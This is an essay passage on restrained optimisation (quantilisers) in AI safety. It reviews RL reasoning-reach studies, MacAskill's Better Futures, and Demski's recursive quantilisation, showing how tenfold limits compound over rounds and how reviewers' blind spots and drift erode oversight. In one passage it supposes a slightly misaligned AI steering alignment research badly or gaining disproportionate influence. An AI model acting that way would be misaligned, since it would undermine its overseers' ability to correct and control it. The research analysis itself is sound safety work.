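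Many common reinforcement learning methods learn nothing when every attempt fails, because they reward each attempt by how far it beats its group's average, and no attempt beats the average if all score zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave the model a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond the edge of its ability, then applied ordinary reinforcement learning, and repeated this three times. Averaged over five models, pass@256 rose 9.8 percentage points above the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5. The method extends a model's reach, but with knowledge from outside the base distribution.

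Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, questioned how often the base model really overtakes the trained one. Four of the models that Yue and colleagues had relied on appeared to fall behind their base models at between 25 and 74 attempts. Three of these crossings failed Yang's statistical tests, and the fourth passed only narrowly, even before correcting for the number of models tested. Limits on answer length also distorted comparisons, because base models tend to write longer answers and so hit the limit more often. DeepScaleR never fell behind its base model with a limit of 8,000 tokens, but clearly did with a limit of 32,000.

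Yang then ran a cleaner test with 1,060 new problems and the longer limit. ProRL's 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 72% on one attempt, against 60% for its base model, but was 2 points behind after 128 attempts. DeepScaleR showed a similar loss. Two 7-billion-parameter models showed no clear loss, and one of them, AceReason, stayed ahead of its base model at every number of attempts up to 128. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) argues that every gain on one attempt brings a loss over many, but if AceReason has such a loss, it was too small to detect or appears only beyond 128 attempts.

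The losses came from a small group of problems. The base model solved two AIME problems equally often, in 14 of 128 attempts each. After ProRL training, the model solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. Yang found that the trained model never solved 2% to 3% of the problems the base model could solve, and repeatedly gave the same wrong answer to each. Among the other problems that the base model had solved only once in 128 or 256 attempts, success typically became two to seven times as likely.

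An ideal system trained with a KL penalty would not have lost any of these problems. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the best policy multiplies the odds of success on every problem by e^(1/β). At β = 0.1 this factor is about 22,000, which raises a 1-in-10,000 chance of success to 69%. A quantiliser whose proxy ranked every correct answer above every wrong one would not lose any either. The losses therefore come from how real training works, and staying close to the base distribution does not make them necessary.

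The typical improvement Yang found on those rarely solved problems was also small enough to fit within a tight limit, since a 0.1-quantiliser can make success up to ten times as likely. A restrained system with an accurate checker could probably have achieved much of what reinforcement learning did for these small models. This does not apply to the few problems that the base model had almost no chance of solving.

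### Steering towards what a model has not learned

The GLIDE experiment gave only weak support to leogao's prediction about steering an image generator trained without faces. A better test would be to train two otherwise identical generators, one on images that include faces and one on images that don't, steer both with the same scoring model, and measure how many good faces each produces at a given distance from its unsteered behaviour.

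*MATH-Beyond* is a looser version of this test. It uses problems that the base models almost never solved, but doesn't remove their subjects from the training data, and an answer checker takes the place of the scoring model. Models trained with reinforcement learning solved 5% to 21% of these problems. Distilled models solved more, much as one would expect if faces were put back into the training images.

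These results fit leogao's prediction, but they do not show that anything was completely absent from the base models. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) lists distillation, easier intermediate problems, search and tools as ways to reach answers to which a model assigns zero probability. A real language model usually assigns some tiny probability to any text, so the practical question is whether a good answer has a probability of one in a thousand or one in a trillion.

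AlphaGo Zero is the strongest evidence against a general claim that feedback cannot teach a system behaviour it never shows at first. It began by playing at random, which produced practically no good games. But it had exact feedback, endless practice and no limit on how far its play could move from that start, whereas leogao was writing about systems that have to stay close to their starting behaviour.

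### New mathematics

The language models in these experiments were far smaller than the leading systems of 2026. Systems trained largely on human writing have recently produced mathematical results that no human had found. This rules out the simplest worry about reach, that a system built from human text can only repeat what people already know.

An AI system's proof of a new theorem does not show whether the system stayed close to its base model, because the finished proof would look the same either way. The theorem may need an idea that the base model would produce once in a thousand attempts, in which case sampling and a reliable checker could find it under a thousandfold limit. Or training may have made common an idea that the base model would produce only once in a trillion attempts.

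A result can also be new without being surprising, for example when its proof is a long series of standard steps that nobody had spent the time to work through. Such a proof is good evidence that ordinary methods can lead to new knowledge, but poor evidence about plans that depend on an idea people would almost never have.

To separate these cases, researchers would need to measure how much more often the full system proves a theorem than its base model does. They could proceed as follows:

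1. Keep a copy of the base model from before reinforcement learning, and choose theorems that do not appear in its training data.
2. Have the base model attempt each theorem many times, and count any valid proof, whatever its wording.
3. Measure how often the full system succeeds, counting its entire search as one attempt.
4. Divide the full system's success rate by the base model's.

If the base model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and the full system succeeds half the time, the ratio of their success rates is 500. A quantiliser with q = 0.002 could match the full system, provided it ranked the correct proofs highest. If the ratio were a billion, a quantiliser would need a q of one billionth or less, which is too weak a limit to be reassuring.

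The whole search has to be counted, because selection can account for much of the ratio. A system that writes 100,000 proofs and keeps one that passes may have raised the chance of success by a factor of up to 100,000, even if each attempt is typical of the base model.

Very large ratios are expensive to measure, since researchers need about three million failed attempts to rule out a one-in-a-million chance of success.

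Splitting a known proof into stages could reduce the number of attempts needed to estimate how likely the base model is to find it. Suppose the model finds the opening idea once in 50 attempts. Given that idea, it finds the central lemma once in 200, and given both, it completes the proof once in 1,000. Its chance of finding this proof unaided is about one in ten million, and a few thousand attempts at each stage would be enough for a fair estimate. The estimate leaves out other proofs of the same theorem, so the model's chance of proving the theorem could be higher.

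Mathematics is also an unusually favourable case, because a program can check a formal proof almost without error. A thousandfold limit does little harm there, since the checker rejects bad proofs. For a city's water supply plan, the score may leave out much that matters, so designers would have to choose a larger q, and the system could not go as far beyond typical behaviour.

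## Can restrained steps lead to a very different good future?

leogao did not argue for his belief that most good futures would look weird from the present. The philosopher William MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, defends a related claim at length. In this series of essays, two of them written with Fin Moorhouse, he argues that humanity could avoid extinction, grow very rich and still end up with a small fraction of the value it could have had.

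### How narrow the target might be

MacAskill compares futures with the "best feasible" one, at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and, if it survives, its future is 10% as good as the best feasible one. Removing every threat to survival would add 0.2 × 0.1, or 2% of the best feasible value. Getting the best feasible future whenever humanity survives would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%.

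His main reason for a figure as low as 10% is that a future's value may be the product of several factors rather than their sum. In one of his examples, a future scores between 0.87 and 0.99 on five factors and 0.03 on a sixth. Its average score is 0.78, but the product is only 0.021. If value is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average future is worth about 0.03, while one in a thousand reaches 0.48. Only about 1.5% of futures reach even half that value.

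His and Moorhouse's factors include how many people there should be, how to treat digital minds, what makes a life go well, and who gets the resources of other star systems. A society could get one of these badly wrong while everyone in it was content.

The two opening essays bear on mild optimisation mainly through this premise, since they are about how rare great futures are, not how hard an AI should pursue them, though MacAskill does want advanced AI to have good values of its own as well as accept correction, which is more than a restrained tool needs. A great future could be rare without being strange, because it might be rare only in getting a dozen familiar things right at once, such as peace, health and fair courts. But MacAskill thinks people have almost no idea yet what the best feasible futures would look like, and some of the possibilities he discusses, such as vast numbers of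 digital minds around other stars, would be very strange.

How much a quantiliser can help depends on how rare very good futures are in its base distribution. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest calling a target narrow if the chance of a future at least half as good as the best feasible one is below about 1%, given survival and given that people try no harder than they do today to bring about the best outcomes. The distribution of futures under those conditions is close to a base distribution for a whole society. If the chance is exactly 1%, and a single decision could determine whether such a future happens, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 could raise the chance to at most 10%, and one with q = 0.01 could in principle make it certain. If the chance is one in a billion, even the second could raise it to at most one in ten million. So a quantiliser may be able to reach some targets that are narrow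 in their sense. But the target is probably far narrower than 1% on moral views where value grows in proportion to resources, because a great future then requires people to put nearly all the resources they can reach to one very specific use.

### What the replies change

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a blog post, calls the argument surprisingly robust but objects that it doesn't allow any of its factors to be negative. A civilisation that spread suffering animals across the universe could be worse than no civilisation, so giving humanity more power might do harm. This objection favours restraint, since anything that increases what an AI can achieve makes terrible futures easier to reach as well as great ones.

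Others dispute the odds of survival. In the discussion of *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill's summary of his case, one reader argued that nobody who looks closely at the problem of aligning superhuman AI can defend a risk of disaster below 10%. MacAskill answered that his illustration used 20%, and that his conclusion would hold for any risk below 90%. The arithmetic supports him. If S is the chance of survival and F is the value of the future given survival, there is more to gain from improving F than S whenever S(1 − F) > (1 − S)F, which simplifies to S > F.

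The same model can count against restraint. With S at 80% and F at 10%, the expected value is 0.08. If designers loosened the restraint on an AI and so cut S, the chance of survival, to 70%, F would only have to rise to 11.4% to keep the expected value the same.

Whether to accept that trade depends heavily on one's moral view. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a safer option with a bolder one. The safer option has a 90% chance of "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people live free and very happy lives, a 5% chance of the best feasible future and a 5% chance of extinction. The bolder option has a 70% chance of the best feasible future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a dystopia. The table gives the expected values based on the essay's illustrative numbers, assuming the dystopia is the worst feasible future.

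| Moral view | Value of common-sense utopia | Safer option | Bolder option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value has no upper or lower limit | 0.0001 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Value has both limits | 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Value has an upper limit only | 0.8 | 0.77 | −999 |

Restrained AI resembles the safer option. Someone who holds the first view would consider the loss from choosing it enormous, while someone who holds either of the others would gladly accept that loss. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that different ways of averaging the views rank the two options in opposite orders, and they draw no strong conclusion about which is better.

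Measuring every future against the best feasible one can make good outcomes sound worthless. Moorhouse warns against this in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, because a future with a tiny fraction of the possible value could still be far better than the world today.

### Bounded tasks, with people deciding the rest

In a January 2026 essay published by Forethought, the research organisation behind the series, MacAskill suggests aiming for "viatopia" rather than directly for an ideal future. Viatopia is an intermediate stage from which society could reach a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. A society at that stage would probably face very little risk of extinction, hold many moral views, keep plenty of options open and make major decisions carefully. An AI could help people reach viatopia without knowing what the best future is.

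Yudkowsky's idea of a task-directed AI divides the work in a similar way. People give the AI a series of limited jobs, each achievable with limited effort, and it has no long-term plan of its own for the world. It might design a vaccine or check a power station's software, and then people decide what to do next. The objection about strange futures is then much weaker, because the AI no longer has to find such a future itself.

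But the tasks have to be important. A company that restrains its own AI gains little if a rival builds a dangerous maximiser. Taylor asked in 2015 how an organisation could use a conservative agent such as a quantiliser to reduce existential risk drastically, for example by shutting down rogue AI projects. She thought it would help to know which capabilities this would require, so that researchers could check whether a conservative agent could provide them.

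The answer depends partly on whose behaviour forms the base distribution. An ordinary engineer almost never shuts down somebody else's project, but a government inspector may do so as part of the job. If one inspection in a thousand uncovers a hidden project, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 that imitates inspectors could raise that rate to as much as one in ten. It could do little about projects in countries where inspectors have no access.

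Gillen expected the first very capable AI, restrained by a method like his, to help solve alignment more permanently. People could then use the solution to build a more powerful AI that stays aligned. Research suits a restrained system in some respects, since people do it every day and the useful steps are often ordinary. If a human team has a 1% chance each year of finding the crucial idea, an AI that quantilises each year's work at q = 0.1 could have a 10% chance. Over twenty years, the chance of success would rise from 18% to 88%.

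But a wrong solution to alignment may look as good as a right one. If the same team also has a 5% chance each year of producing a convincing but mistaken solution, and reviewers score the two equally, the AI will produce the right one 10% of the time and a mistaken one 50%. No program can check whether a new AI will behave well in untested situations, as one could check a formal proof.

Bounded tasks also leave all the moral questions to people. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that a society that hits the narrow target will probably have aimed at it, and a task-directed AI does not make people do that. People may also have little time to think about these questions. If AI speeds up industry enough, the settlement of other star systems could begin within decades or even years, and it could determine who controls almost all the resources humanity will ever reach.

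### Moving the base distribution

The alternative is to let the AI itself go further, one restrained step at a time. Cannell suggests one way to do this, which is to retrain a planner on its own plans. For a quantiliser, the agent's choices in one round would become the base distribution for the next.

Suppose the developers do this with q = 0.1 and leave the goal unchanged. The first round keeps the best tenth of the original distribution and makes every action in it ten times as likely. The second keeps the best tenth of that tenth, and so on. After k rounds,

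Q_k(a) = γ(a) / q^k, if a is in the top fraction q^k of the original distribution

Q_k(a) = 0, otherwise

| Rounds at q = 0.1 | Equivalent single q | Highest chance of a one-in-a-billion plan | Limit on expected hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 million | 10 times the original |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1,000 times |
| 6 | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 times |
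| 9 | 1 in a billion | Certain | 1,000,000,000 times |

Six rounds at 0.1 are therefore the same as one round with q set to one in a million. The agent's reach grows a million-fold, and so does the hidden harm it may cause. The third column applies equally to a brilliant plan and a disastrous one that scores too highly on the proxy goal. Small steps gain nothing here, because each round uses the same ranking as the last.

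Quantilising in repeated rounds does save computing power. A single quantiliser with q at one in a million has to draw about a million samples for each decision, while six rounds with q at one in ten need about ten samples per decision in each round, plus the computation to train a new model after every round. This saving makes the method tempting and removes a practical obstacle that might have stopped developers from choosing such a small q. The method also hides the combined effect from developers, who see only a tenfold limit in each round, relative to a base distribution that they may still think of as typical behaviour.

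Developers can get a better trade-off only by adding something between rounds that the original ranking lacked, such as a corrected goal, experimental results or a reviewer's objection.

### Recursive quantilisation

Abram Demski tried to build such corrections into the procedure with recursive quantilisation, which he first sketched in 2018 as an idea that seemed fairly hopeless but interesting to pursue. Since nobody knows how to write down a safe base distribution, an AI would have to learn one from people's feedback. But learning involves a search, which can exploit flaws in the feedback just as a maximiser exploits flaws in a score. Demski proposed quantilising that search too. This requires a base distribution over base distributions, which the AI also has to learn, and so on without end.

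At first, the AI would have very broad guesses about what is safe, barely optimise, and mostly ask people questions. It would apply what it learned at each level to all the others, so people would in effect be teaching it a single concept of doing things in a way that isn't "fishy".

Demski's later version, *Recursive Quantilizers II*, selects among question-answering systems instead of plans. Each system can answer ordinary questions, and also questions about how to find better systems. The procedure is as follows:

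1. People supply a base distribution over such systems and a rule for scoring them.
2. A quantiliser uses these to produce a new distribution over better systems.
3. Developers train a faster model to imitate the new distribution.
4. They draw two systems from it independently, and ask one for a safe base distribution and the other for a scoring rule.
5. They quantilise again with these two answers, then repeat from step 3 until another round changes nothing.

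No system scores itself. People's feedback fully controls the first round, which takes that feedback literally, though later systems may interpret it more intelligently. The calculation above does not apply here because the goal can improve. A better scoring rule might give a low score to a disaster that the previous rule ranked near the top.

Nothing guarantees that judgement will improve fast enough to keep repeated rounds safe. If the base distribution has a probability c of catastrophe, the 1/q bound limits the risk of one round to c/q. With c at one in a thousand and q at 0.1, the first round has a risk of up to 1%. If c stays the same in every later round, the risk over a hundred rounds can reach 63%. If c halves each round, which a comment on Demski's post suggests as a possible requirement, the total risk stays below 2% however many rounds there are. But a base distribution taken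 straight from the last round's output may be ten times as risky as the one before, and better judgement would then have to cut that risk twentyfold to halve c.

Demski also worried that errors would cascade. A poor scoring rule selects a poor system, which then supplies the scoring rule or base distribution for the next round, and nothing necessarily corrects the error. Each round can repair the last one's mistakes only if the process starts close enough to good values. Many other sets of values are equally self-consistent, and a process that reached one of them would stay there.

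This can make the bound useless from the start. Suppose one system in a million in the first base distribution is both capable and well aligned, but one in a thousand would lead to catastrophe. Selecting the good ones requires a q near one in a million, so the upper bound on the probability of catastrophe, c/q, is about 1,000. Since no probability can exceed 1, this bound rules nothing out. Demski came to suspect that quantilisers were the wrong starting point for the project.

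The same comment proposes drawing only small modifications of the current system, so that catastrophic modifications need to be rare only among those small ones. It is hard to decide what counts as small. A system might give almost the same answers as its predecessor and keep the same values, but prefer that its own successor have those values reversed. Developers would then have to compare the successors as well, and the successors' successors, which gets harder at every stage.

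### What people can add between rounds

Human review is the most obvious source of new information. Suppose people examine the plans after each of the six rounds at q = 0.1 and remove some of the harmful ones. The table covers the case where harmful plans are rare and all of them score highly enough to survive selection.

| Review after each round | Expected harm after six rounds, relative to the original |
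|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 times |
| Removes half of the harmful plans | 15,625 times |
| Removes nine tenths of them | The same |
| Removes nine tenths, but 1% of the original harm is of a kind reviewers never notice | About 10,000 times |

Designers want the result in the third row, where reach grows a million-fold at no extra risk, provided that the reviewers don't also reject the good plans. If they reject half the good plans each time because the plans look unfamiliar, reach grows only 15,625-fold.

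The last row is more realistic. Reviewing a plan six times does not help if every reviewer misses the same harm, and by the end almost all the remaining harm is harm that reviewers cannot see. Their blind spots therefore matter much more over many rounds than in a single decision.

People are likely to miss more as situations become less familiar. Weird examples are hard to judge even one at a time, and reviewers in Demski's scheme would have to judge distributions of plans, and then distributions of those distributions. They would need to see typical and atypical members of each, and to check the code for signs that it was pursuing a goal of its own. Demski thought useful feedback at these higher levels would require a massive advance in tools for understanding AI systems.

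Demski later hoped the AI could work out what people would say if they had better working memories. He acknowledged that this needs care, because an AI that extends people's actual judgements to the higher levels may copy their incompetence at those levels.

Moral errors are even harder to catch, because the reviewers may not regard them as errors. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that most people since farming began have lived in societies with practices such as slavery and the subjugation of women, and that the wrong was often not obvious at the time, even to the victims. A reviewer in 1700 who checked each new plantation against ordinary practice would have approved it. Societies can produce new moral information, as they did when people turned against slavery, but that took generations. An AI that completed a round every week would complete many more before its reviewers recognised such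 an error.

People can judge a step much better when they can measure its results. For example, they can see whether fewer children are dying of malaria, even if they don't understand how the drug works. Restrained steps are therefore most promising where each one has a clear result that appears before the next begins.

A critic of Demski's scheme preferred a design that relies on this kind of checking. The AI would fall back on a safe standard policy in any situation not on an approved list, which people would lengthen over time. If the list were too short, the AI would simply fail at its task, and people would notice. The critic expected this to work for systems well beyond human ability, which could then help to design their successors. Demski was less confident, because a system only slightly cleverer than any human, with values only somewhat wrong, might steer alignment research in a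 bad direction or gain hugely disproportionate influence on society.

### Small steps towards a narrow target

MacAskill's own model gives some hope for gradual improvement. If value is the product of five factors and each begins at 0.5, the total is about 0.03. Raising one factor at a time by 0.1 brings them all to 0.9 in twenty steps, and the total to about 0.59. Each step is an improvement, so people could reach a very narrow target without making a large leap. They only need to know which direction is better for each factor, but they disagree about this on questions such as how many people there should be.

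MacAskill and Moorhouse compare reaching a near-best future to sailing to an island. A reader in the *Better Futures* discussion preferred to think of improving the ship, so that society moves reliably into better waters. Such a society might stop at a local peak, a state that no small change would improve, and never find the island. But the reader argued that, given the series' own pessimism, a society aiming for the island would probably miss it too, and might end up worse off than one that had improved the ship.

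This is a strong case for restrained steps as long as people can undo their mistakes. It is weaker for decisions such as dividing up other star systems, where the first settlers may permanently keep what they take. Some changes also make things worse before they make them better. The comment on Demski's post proposes that every round must improve on the last, which would rule out such changes.

### Drift

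Every step in a series can pass review and the series can still end somewhere nobody would have chosen at the start. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* observes that slight changes to each generation could soon transform humanity beyond recognition if each change encourages more of the same kind. The distance travelled depends on the direction of the steps as well as their size. A hundred equal steps taken forwards or backwards at random typically end about ten steps from the start, while a hundred in the same direction end a hundred away. An AI that ranks every step by the same flawed proxy is more likely to keep moving in one direction.

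The reviewers' standards may drift too. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that future people could engineer their own preferences, and those of their children, to be highly satisfied with mediocre circumstances. If AI advice gradually had the same effect, each year's reviewers would approve changes that the previous year's reviewers would have refused, and surveys might show satisfaction rising the whole time.

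A limit on how far behaviour can move from last year's cannot prevent a large change over many years, because the yearly limits compound. Six successive tenfold limits, for example, allow a million-fold change. Measuring the limit from the original base distribution can prevent this, but then the AI can never go beyond that limit, even after people have learned enough to want it to.

People also disagree about which changes count as drift. Moorhouse contrasts a "humanity forever" view, on which a great future has to keep recognisably human values, with the view that a great future must differ radically from humanity today, including in its values. Growing distance from the starting point is a warning sign on the first view, while on the second some of that distance is the goal. The end of slavery, for example, would have looked like drift to many people in 1700.

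Designers could keep comparing each plan with both last year's base distribution and the original one. A plan that is at most ten times as likely as it was last year might go ahead after an ordinary review. If it is also a thousand times as likely as it was under the original distribution, people could hold it back for a slower review of all the steps since the beginning, and ask whether they would have accepted those steps as a single change.
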